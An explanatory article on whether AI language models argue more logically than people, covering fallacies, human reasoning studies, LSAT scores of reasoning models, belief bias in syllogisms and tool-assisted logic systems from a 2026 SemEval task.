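# Can AI systems argue more logically than people and expose their fallacies?

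## What it means to argue well, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Both kinds can produce an argument on almost any subject in seconds, and both can criticise someone else's argument, so researchers have compared them with people on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to formal debates. Understanding those comparisons requires some terms from logic and a little statistics.

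### Validity, soundness and fallacy

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. Both premises are false, but nobody could accept them and consistently deny the conclusion. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, as in "All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air."

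Validity usually depends only on an argument's form, while soundness also depends on whether its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly presents as sound an argument that tigers have no scales because tigers are mammals and no mammals have scales. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but it is unsound because pangolins are mammals and have scales. Spotting this error requires some knowledge of zoology as well as logic.

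A fallacy is a recognisable pattern of bad reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". A formal fallacy has an invalid logical form. One example is the argument that all popes live in the Vatican and John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. This sounds right to anyone who remembers him as pope, but the same form would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and so is the Earth. An informal fallacy has a fault in its content, relevance or evidence. Rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands on the grounds that the police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence is an *ad hominem* fallacy, because her arrest has no bearing on whether the plan would work.

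Informal fallacies are harder to identify than formal ones because many of them come in degrees. Someone making a slippery-slope argument opposes a first step because they think it will lead to disaster. The argument is poor if the later steps are unlikely and decent if they are probable, so a reader often needs facts about the world to decide whether it is a fallacy. A logician can prove that a syllogism is invalid, but when a fallacy-spotting test uses newspaper comments, human annotators write the answer key, and expert annotators disagree substantially on one widely used collection.

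Finding a fallacy does not settle whether the conclusion is true. John Paul II really was a pope, however badly the argument above supports the claim. Inferring that a conclusion is false because someone argued for it badly is itself a formal fallacy, known as the fallacy fallacy. An AI system that checks people's reasoning and correctly finds a fallacy in a speech has shown only that the speech's argument does not support its conclusion, which may still be true.

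A valid argument can mislead too. Most often this is because it has a false premise, which checking the logic won't reveal. For example, someone might argue that if the streets are wet, it must have rained, and the streets are wet, so it has rained. The reasoning is valid, but the first premise is false because a street cleaner could have wet the streets. A valid argument can also mislead by assuming the point in dispute, which logicians call begging the question. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, and a speaker argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. The conclusion follows, but only because the speaker has assumed what is contested, that an execution is murder rather than justified killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a failure to give reasons rather than a failure of logic, so a checker that tested only validity would accept the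 argument.

### Judging, constructing and exposing

Arguing well can refer to at least three abilities. The first is judging whether the conclusion of an existing argument follows and how strong its support is. The second is constructing an argument, which means finding true premises that lead to the conclusion. The third is exposing a flaw in someone else's argument, which requires finding the faulty step and explaining the fault without objecting to the good steps. A person or a model may do well at one of these and badly at another. Persuading an audience is a separate skill, since an argument can win people over with inaccurate claims.

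People are better at some of these abilities than at others, in a fairly regular pattern. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that human reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. Improving one's own private beliefs was at most a secondary use. They start from the premise that listeners need protection from misinformation. A listener who won't take a claim on trust may still accept it if the speaker can show that it follows from things the listener already believes, and the listener can check that link. Exchanging reasons therefore makes communication more reliable for both sides.

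The theory predicts that people will look mostly for arguments that support their own side (confirmation bias) and scrutinise opposing arguments more carefully. It also predicts that reasoning will work best in groups whose members disagree. Much of the evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Mercier and Sperber report that about 10% of people solve it alone, while in group experiments the figure reached 80%. Transcripts of the discussions suggest that most members changed their minds only after somebody had convinced them, rather than by deferring to the cleverest member. Groups whose members already agree do not get this benefit, and discussion tends to harden their views.

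Whether reasoning evolved for this purpose is much harder to establish, and Mercier and Sperber concede that archaeology can hardly supply evidence. But experimenters can directly test the contrast between producing and evaluating arguments, whether or not the evolutionary account is true.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did so by showing people their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They recruited 237 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to solve five short logic problems, explaining each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an explanation from "another participant", and could revise their own answer. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real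 answer and explanation as the other person's.

Slightly under half of the participants did not notice. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their own arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than those for right ones (41%). The share of this group with the right answer to that problem rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether the improvement came just from seeing the problem twice. Participants gave an intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change their answer. Writing the justification had almost no effect. On the problem that the researchers would later manipulate, participants changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference well within chance. The researchers later showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Those who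 missed the switch rejected 58% of these arguments, and they again rejected bad ones (69%) more often than good ones (43%).

The main results exclude everyone who reported spotting the trick, and participants who had solved the switched problem correctly were more likely to spot it. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, therefore raised the possibility that some of the remaining participants were just not paying much attention. That is a fair concern about the size of the effect, but inattention alone does not explain why the same people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Outside criticism is also imprecise, since these participants rejected more than two in five of their own good arguments. The record of human critics therefore includes false positives, which are good arguments wrongly flagged as flawed, as well as the flaws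 they catch.

Language models show a similar asymmetry. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places, once in the user's message and once in the model's own half-finished reply, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The blind spot is the share of the success rate that disappears when the error sits in the model's own text:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error ÷ success after the user's error)

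A model that corrected 80% of the errors attributed to the user but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 openly available models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so in most of these cases the models were able to fix the error but didn't do so without the added word.

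Tsui attributes the gap to training data. The typical example in the ordinary training sets he examined contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two of the sets generated by reasoning models contains dozens. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes up the same finding but treats it as an open theoretical question why producing text should make a model less likely to detect an error in it.

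Tests with planted errors probably exaggerate how much this matters in practice. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors when Tsui took mistakes they had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The 64.5% is also not comparable to Trouche's 56%, because the first figure measures failures to correct an error and the second counts rejected arguments, including good ones.

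### Better than whom?

"People" is a vague standard of comparison. The average person in these studies is usually an online volunteer who earns a few dollars and has no training in logic. A trained person has practised the task, like a law-school applicant who has spent months on sample questions. An expert, such as a mathematician who referees proofs or a champion debater, does it for a living. A model that beats the average person may lose badly to the expert, so a claim that AI reasons better than humans means little unless it specifies which humans. These comparisons also usually test people working alone, which the Wason results show is an unusually weak way for people to reason. A model that solved the card puzzle half the time would beat most individuals and lose to most small groups.

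### Four meanings of "unbiased"

People often hope that a machine will be less biased than they are, but "less biased" can mean several things. It can mean judging whether an argument is valid without being swayed by how believable its conclusion is, an error called belief bias. It can also mean ignoring who is speaking, ignoring what the listener wants to hear, or applying the same standard to arguments from the political left and right. These properties are separate, so a model could ignore the author's name and still tell its user that the user's own essay is excellent.

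The most familiar ideal is that an argument should be judged the same way whoever makes it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) write that a mathematical proof should convince a competent audience equally well whether it comes from a scoundrel or an honest person. They expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort listeners put into following an argument, but not what they conclude after a given amount of effort. When they and their colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, the source made no apparent difference.

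A larger recent experiment found that authorship labels had a big effect on how people rated fallacious comments. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. People had written all of them with AI assistance, but the researchers randomly varied the authorship label. Fallacious comments scored about 3.4 when the label credited a human, or a human with AI help. The same comments scored between 2.4 and 2.6 when the label credited AI, or AI with human help, or when there was no label. Comments without a fallacy scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Participants who saw the human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that trust reduces effort.

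Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the labels barely changed the models' ratings of the logic. In this sense, the models were less biased than the people.

The models were not obviously more discerning than people. When comments had no label, people rated good ones about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was about 1.2 for Gemini and about 0.7 for each of the other two models. People and models may use a rating scale differently, so these gaps are only a rough guide. But they matter, because a program that gave every comment a 3 would be unbiased in all four senses and still fail to separate good comments from fallacious ones.

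### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well a critic finds flaws, researchers need to count both the flaws it misses and the good arguments it wrongly flags. For example, if 10 of 100 arguments are fallacious, a critic might miss 2 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacious (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Good (90) | 9 | 81 |

Precision is the share of flagged arguments that really are fallacious, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. Recall is the share of fallacious arguments that the detector caught, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Both measures come from research on search engines, where, in the terms of the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, precision is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

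F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 ÷ (0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 0.59

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged all 100 arguments would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give a misleadingly high 0.55. Accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 90 of the 100 arguments correctly, one more than the detector in the table.

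F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a given use. An editor who will reread every flagged passage can tolerate low precision, but a website that publicly labels its users' comments as fallacious cannot, since more than half of the labels in this example would be wrong.

Precision also depends on how common fallacies are in the test material. If the same detector checks 100 arguments, 50 of them fallacious, it still catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, which makes 40 correct flags and 5 wrong ones. Its precision rises to 89% and its F1 to 0.84, although the detector has not improved. Experimenters often use an even split to get enough examples of each kind. Nahar and colleagues did so, and acknowledge that 16 fallacies in 32 comments is presumably more than readers meet in real life.

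## The law-school admission test

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is a multiple-choice exam for people applying to law schools, mostly in the United States and Canada. About two thirds of its questions ask the test taker to analyse a short argument. Many applicants have practised for it, so researchers can use it to compare models with trained people.

*LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns* (Kelly and Morgan, 2026) describes the current format, which dates from August 2024. It includes two logical reasoning sections of 25 or 26 questions each and one reading comprehension section of 27 questions. Test takers have 35 minutes for each section. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the exam, converts the number of correct answers to a score between 120 and 180 and adjusts for differences in difficulty between versions.

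### What the questions ask

A logical reasoning question consists of a short passage, usually an argument, and five possible answers. LSAC's *Logical Reasoning* lists skills such as identifying flaws, detecting assumptions and determining how additional evidence affects an argument. Test takers don't need to know terms such as "ad hominem" or "syllogism".

One of the examples in LawHub's *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions 1* involves an executive who placed advertisements in a travel magazine and on its website. The website advertisements drew an unusually weak response. The executive had no data on the print ones but concluded that they had probably done badly too. The question asks how the executive reasoned, but the same argument could serve for other question types:

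- A flaw question would ask what is wrong with the argument. The executive overlooks the possibility that print readers and website visitors respond differently.
- A weakening question would ask which new fact damages the argument. One candidate is that a technical fault hid the website advertisements from most visitors.
- An assumption question would ask for an unstated premise, for example that nothing peculiar to the website caused the weak response.

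Assumption questions ask for either a sufficient or a necessary assumption. Suppose someone argues that geckos are cold-blooded because they are reptiles. Adding "all reptiles are cold-blooded" makes the argument valid, so Manhattan Prep's *What’s Tested on LSAT Logical Reasoning*, a guide from a test-preparation company, classes it as a sufficient assumption. "Geckos aren't mammals" is only a necessary assumption, because the argument needs it but adding it does not make the conclusion follow.

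Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reproduces an assumption question from the April 2025 exam. Some scholars believe that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government other than China's to issue paper currency. A researcher replies that they are wrong. In 1685 the government of New France, a French colony in North America, ran short of coins and paid its soldiers in Quebec with playing cards. The cards had an official value, and people could spend them or later exchange them for coins. The question asks which assumption would make the researcher's conclusion follow. In paraphrase, the choices are:

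- (A) Playing cards in Quebec at the time were made of paper.
- (B) China issued no paper currency in the 1600s.
- (C) People in Massachusetts had no access to playing cards before 1690.
- (D) Massachusetts did not issue its currency because of a coin shortage.
- (E) Every government that issued paper currency in the 1600s left records of it.

The answer is (A). The passage establishes that the cards were currency but not what they were made of. If they were paper, New France had a paper currency five years before Massachusetts, and the scholars are wrong.

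DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, found this gap. Its written reasoning contrasted the "paper currency" in the conclusion with the "playing cards" in the evidence, then considered the possibility that the cards were not paper, in which case the scholars might still be right. It rejected (B) because the scholars' claim already excludes China.

DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B chose (C). It is about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1, and its developer trained it to imitate the larger model's reasoning, a method called distillation. It assumed that the cards were paper, which is probably why it missed that the researcher's argument depended on that assumption. It also rejected (A) partly on the grounds that the late 1600s came after 1685. It favoured (C) on the grounds that earlier playing cards in Massachusetts would undermine New France's claim to be first, but people can own playing cards without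 their government issuing them as money.

The small model's reasoning looked much like the large one's. It went through the options in turn and often stopped to reconsider. Writing more did not help either. A second, slightly larger distilled model wrote five times as much as DeepSeek-R1, went back and forth between (D) and (E), and settled on (D).

### Near-perfect scores

Ku tested eight reasoning models on two sets of questions. The first was the April 2025 exam, which had 50 logical reasoning and 27 reading comprehension questions. LSAC disclosed it after the stated end date of every model's training data. The second set had 1,037 questions from ten older exams, 633 of them logical reasoning. The models received one question at a time. Random guessing would have scored about 20%.

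| Model | April 2025 exam | Older exams, logical reasoning | Older exams, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 57.0% | 63.2% |

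Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions on the April 2025 exam correctly, partly by luck. When Ku changed the prompt, shuffled the answer choices or ran the exam again, the model missed between one and three questions. At its 97.2% accuracy on the older exams, it would answer all 77 questions correctly about one time in nine if errors were independent (0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11). DeepSeek-R1 also had a perfect score under each of two alternative prompts.

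Ku notes that a test-taker could make one mistake on this version and still score 180, so GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with one error each, would have received the same score as Kimi, which made none.

### Switching off the thinking phase

Ku switched off the thinking phase, which produces the models' intermediate steps, to test how much those steps contribute. This was possible only with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On the April 2025 exam, GPT-5 went from one error to five and Claude Opus 4 from one to seven. On the older exams, which give a firmer estimate because they have many more questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude's from 97.9% to 95.4%.

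These drops look small because the scores are so close to 100%, but GPT-5's errors rose from about 12 to about 47 and Claude's from about 22 to about 48. Ku says the thinking phase removed about half of GPT-5's remaining errors, but these figures imply about three quarters.

Scores fell most on logical reasoning. Claude lost 3.9 percentage points on those questions and only 0.2 on reading comprehension, while GPT-5 lost 3.8 and 2.7. Intermediate steps seem to help more with analysing an argument than with understanding a passage.

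Even without the thinking phase, both models did well by human standards. Claude got seven questions wrong. Test Ninjas, a test-preparation site, estimates that ten wrong answers give a score of about 170, higher than roughly 94% of human scores. Switching off the thinking phase may not have removed all step-by-step reasoning, since a model can still write out reasoning in its visible reply before giving its answer.

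Both distilled models wrote long chains of steps and still missed more than a third of the questions, so a thinking phase is not enough by itself. In a small pilot, Ku trained a copy of the 7B model to grade reasoning, using official explanations for 209 other questions. The original model then answered each question on the April 2025 exam five times, and the grader picked the answer with the best reasoning. This raised the number of correct answers from 40 to 49 out of 77. Choosing the most common of the five answers instead gave 43.

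### Did the models beat the best people?

Ku writes that even the strongest human performers score below 180, and cites a median of 174 among people admitted to Harvard Law School. The median doesn't support this claim, because half of those people scored 174 or higher. In fact, a human expert who reviewed the explanations Ku used to train the grader had scored 180.

In LSAC's *LSAT Percentile Table*, which covers the testing years from 2023 to 2026, 99.85% of scores are below 180, so about 0.15% are perfect. At that rate, the 173,341 tests that Kelly and Morgan count in 2024–25 would include about 260 scores of 180. Perfect scores are becoming more common. The share was 0.11% in the previous table, LSAC's *LSAT Percentiles*, and the number of 180s has risen by more than 47% in the current admissions cycle, according to Spivey Consulting's *2026–27 Cycle Data Update with Dave Killoran* (2026).

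The best models therefore tied with the top human scorers, a few hundred people a year, and outscored almost everyone who takes the exam. The median score is about 154. Because the scale stops at 180, the exam can't show whether a model reasons better than the top scorers.

A person taking the LSAT has about 80 seconds per question and must keep up that pace for three scored sections, while Ku's models had no comparable time limit. This difference matters if the test partly measures speed, as some research Ku cites suggests, but it matters less for whether a model can identify the flaw in an argument at all.

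Progress up to this point was fast. Ku cites OpenAI's 2023 figures of 149 for GPT-3.5 and 163 for GPT-4, which then put them at the 40th and 88th percentiles. Human scores have risen since, so the same scores now rank at about the 33rd and 80th percentiles. The exam also included an analytical reasoning section of logic puzzles until August 2024, so GPT-4's 163 and GPT-5's 180 are not strictly comparable.

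Newer models have since replaced the large ones that Ku tested. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes a reporter's informal test of one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on South Korea's university entrance exam. The model answered all 28 English reading questions and all 46 mathematics questions correctly, using a computer program to check two of the mathematics answers.

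### Could the models have seen the answers?

If exam questions appear in a model's training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. It is a real possibility for the ten older exams because they all predate the end of the models' training data.

Ku checked for memorisation mainly by comparing scores on the two sets, since a model that had memorised the older questions should do worse on the new ones. Three of the six large models did better on the April 2025 exam and three did worse, all by three percentage points or less. Shuffling the answer choices also made almost no difference. GPT-5's accuracy on the older exams went from 98.8% to 98.7%, which rules out the simplest form of memorisation, where a model remembers only the letter of the correct answer.

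Neither check is conclusive. One question on the April 2025 exam is worth 1.3 percentage points, so a small benefit from memorisation could easily go unnoticed. The exams may also differ in difficulty, which is why LSAC adjusts its scores. A model that had memorised the text of a correct answer could still find it after shuffling. The newer exam is new to the models only if the stated training dates are accurate and developers added no later material, which outsiders can't easily verify. Still, large-scale memorisation would probably have produced a bigger gap than Ku found.

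Even on a new exam, the style of question is familiar. Models may have read many old LSAT questions and explanations. Human applicants practise on the same kind of material, so this isn't cheating, but it means a high score may not carry over to arguments in a less familiar format.

Ku is also the study's only author, and a co-author might have caught the mistaken claim about human scores. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* on its website, but conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments. The accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the paper's commentary, because LSAC supplies the questions and correct answers, and Ku printed the prompts so anyone can repeat the test.

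### What five answer choices leave out

In an LSAT flaw question, the test taker knows that the argument is flawed and chooses from five possible flaws. Someone reading a newspaper column has to decide whether anything is wrong, find the problem and put it into words. Because the argument in a flaw question is always flawed, these questions also don't measure how often a model would object to a good argument. A model could score 180 and still produce many false positives on ordinary writing, where most arguments may be acceptable.

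A model can also reach the correct answer through imperfect reasoning. The playing-card question asks for a sufficient assumption, one that would make the conclusion follow. DeepSeek-R1 called it a necessary-assumption question, as Ku does, and looked for an assumption the argument needs. Both approaches lead to (A), so the mistake didn't change the answer. It could have produced a wrong answer on a question where the two kinds of assumption led to different choices.

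The exam score doesn't measure the ability to construct arguments either. LSAC requires applicants to submit a separate piece of argumentative writing, but it doesn't count towards the 120–180 score, and Ku did not test it.

Results from other written exams are mixed. *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the top human scorers on the University of Tokyo's entrance exams. Cram-school teachers marked the written answers, and the model earned only 25% on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports a much better result in contract law. Sixteen professors wrote answers to 40 questions, then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a model. They preferred the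 model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Writing these answers is closer to a lawyer's work than answering multiple-choice questions, but the comparisons measured which answer experts preferred, not whether its reasoning was free of flaws.

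## Syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories, usually with the words "all", "no" or "some". Researchers can use formal rules to check whether a syllogism is valid, then fill the same form with more or less believable content to study belief bias.

In a standard example, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the argument is invalid, because roses could need water without being flowers. The error is easier to see in another argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects.

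### Four kinds of syllogism

To separate logic from belief, experimenters write syllogisms of four kinds. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these examples:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
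| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

Logic and belief agree in the arguments about robins and mice, so someone who skipped the premises and just asked whether the conclusion was true would judge both correctly. The same person would misjudge the arguments about whales and roses, because logic and belief conflict there.

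Across the three experiments in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), people accepted 89% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions but only 56% of those with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 71% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

People accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion, so they did notice the logic. But belief influenced their answers more than logic did. Based on these figures, people were right about 90% of the time when logic and belief agreed and about 43% of the time when they conflicted, which is worse than guessing.

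*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that language models share the bias in both syllogisms and the Wason card puzzle.

### Fourteen models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 by hand and made three variants of each, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it didn't.

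On average, the models' accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, but the gap varied greatly between models. The table shows five of them. The last two rows show hypothetical programs that give the same answer to every question, with scores calculated from the number of syllogisms of each kind.

| | Valid arguments accepted | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap (points) |
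|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6% | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |
| Always "incorrect" | 0% | 78.0% | 25.6% | +52.4 |
| Always "correct" | 100% | 22.0% | 74.4% | −52.4 |

Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made most of the syllogisms in the "agree" group invalid and most of those in the "conflict" group valid. A program that rejected every argument would therefore seem to have a severe belief bias, even though its answers didn't depend on the conclusions. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, rejected nearly every syllogism, which probably explains most of its gap. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many, and its gap has the opposite sign.

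The average of 10.8 points is therefore a poor measure of belief bias. The near-perfect scores are more informative, because a model could not get them by habitually accepting or rejecting conclusions. Six of the 14 models judged more than 95% of the syllogisms correctly, and four of those six had gaps of less than two points, compared with about 47 points for people in the 1983 experiments. High scores did not depend on size, since GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.5% and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.8%.

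### Validity and plausibility inside a model

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked inside ten openly available models to find out why a language model would confuse a valid argument with a believable conclusion. They used 1,280 syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the syllogisms had plausible conclusions, meaning ones that are true in the real world.

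They tested each model with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The results below show the share of arguments accepted by Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, next to the human figures from 1983.

| | People | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89% | 100% | 99% |
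| Valid, unbelievable | 56% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 71% | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The people and the model saw different syllogisms, so only the broad pattern of their results can be compared. When the model answered directly, it rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions about as often as people did. It was much better than people at rejecting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Most of the model's bias disappeared when it wrote out its reasoning.

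To find out where the bias comes from, Bertolazzi and colleagues examined the models' activations. These are long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a text. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. The researchers looked for two such directions:

1. They had a model classify syllogisms as valid or invalid, and recorded its activations just before each answer.
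2. They averaged the activations for the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is the validity direction.
3. They repeated this with single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", which the model had to call true or false. This gave them the plausibility direction.
4. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

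The similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. As a check, they compared the validity direction with directions from two other yes-or-no tasks, judging whether a request was harmless and judging which of two categories contained the other. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility is not just a by-product of answering yes-or-no questions.

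Similar directions don't prove that one concept influences judgements about the other, so the researchers tested this with activation steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model works. In the later layers, adding the validity direction switched nearly all "invalid" answers to "valid", and subtracting it did the reverse. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while the model judged validity also flipped most of its answers in some of the later layers, though plausibility shouldn't affect a purely logical judgement. The validity direction likewise changed the models' answers about whether statements were true.

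The overlap also helped predict how biased a model was. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured bias as how much plausibility changes accuracy on average, on a scale from 0 (no influence) to 1 (plausibility alone determines the answer). Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 when it answered directly, and the same calculation on the 1983 figures for people gives 0.47. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, bias was about 0.06 higher for each extra 0.1 of similarity between the two directions.

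Finally, they tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task, scaled up the difference, and added it at a single layer. Bias fell from 0.35 to 0.07 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.04 in Qwen3-14B. They picked the layer that gave the best results, so the effect may be weaker on new problems.

Removing the bias raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its remaining mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was believable. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.5% to 96.7%. The second figure is identical to the model's chain-of-thought accuracy, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

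The similarity between the two directions doesn't fully explain the bias, because chain-of-thought prompting greatly reduced the bias but left the directions about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activations only just before the answer, so they can't say what changes while a model writes out its reasoning. They also don't know why the directions are similar. They guess that most valid arguments in the training data have true premises, so models are trained on few examples in which validity and truth differ.

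### Handing the logic to another program

Another way to avoid belief bias is to stop the language model from judging validity. Several teams tried this in a 2026 competition run by SemEval, a series of workshops where researchers build systems for the same language task and compare results. Task 11 asked for systems that judge syllogisms by their form, regardless of content. Its main English test had 191 syllogisms.

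Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, with letters in place of the categories. A short program then applied fixed rules. Given the argument about roses, such a system would work as follows:

1. The language model replaces flowers with A, things that need water with B, and roses with C. The argument becomes "All A are B. All C are B. So all C are A."
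2. The program finds the category that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, which is B, and notes that it comes second in both premises.
3. It looks up this arrangement of categories, together with the pattern "all, all, all", in a list of the 24 valid forms out of 256 possible ones.
4. The form isn't on the list, so the program rejects the argument.

The program never receives the word "roses", so beliefs about roses can't affect its answer. Muhamad and colleagues report 100% accuracy and no measured bias on the English test. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports a perfect score with a similar lookup method.

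Other teams used theorem provers, programs that search for a formal proof of a conclusion. Unlike a list of 24 forms, provers can handle many arguments that are not syllogisms. For *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into logical notation, and a prover called Prover9 then checked whether the conclusion followed. This was 95.8% accurate on 500 practice syllogisms, compared with 84.2% when the same model judged the arguments by itself. When the model both translated the sentences and judged the formulas, accuracy was 79.2%. Translation alone did not help, so the improvement came from the prover.

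In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026* (2026), five classifiers vote on each argument, and a theorem prover called Z3 settles only the disputed cases. This raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 94.3%, in tests on the training data. A theorem prover isn't essential for high scores, though. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report 96.3% for a 7B model trained on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real-world terms.

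These systems still depend on a correct translation. In one syllogism, Qwen3 4B turned "not composed of computers" into a new category, "noncomputer". The translation didn't state that this meant the opposite of "computer", so Prover9 couldn't find the proof. A prover also gives a definite answer to whatever argument it receives, even if the translation has changed the meaning.

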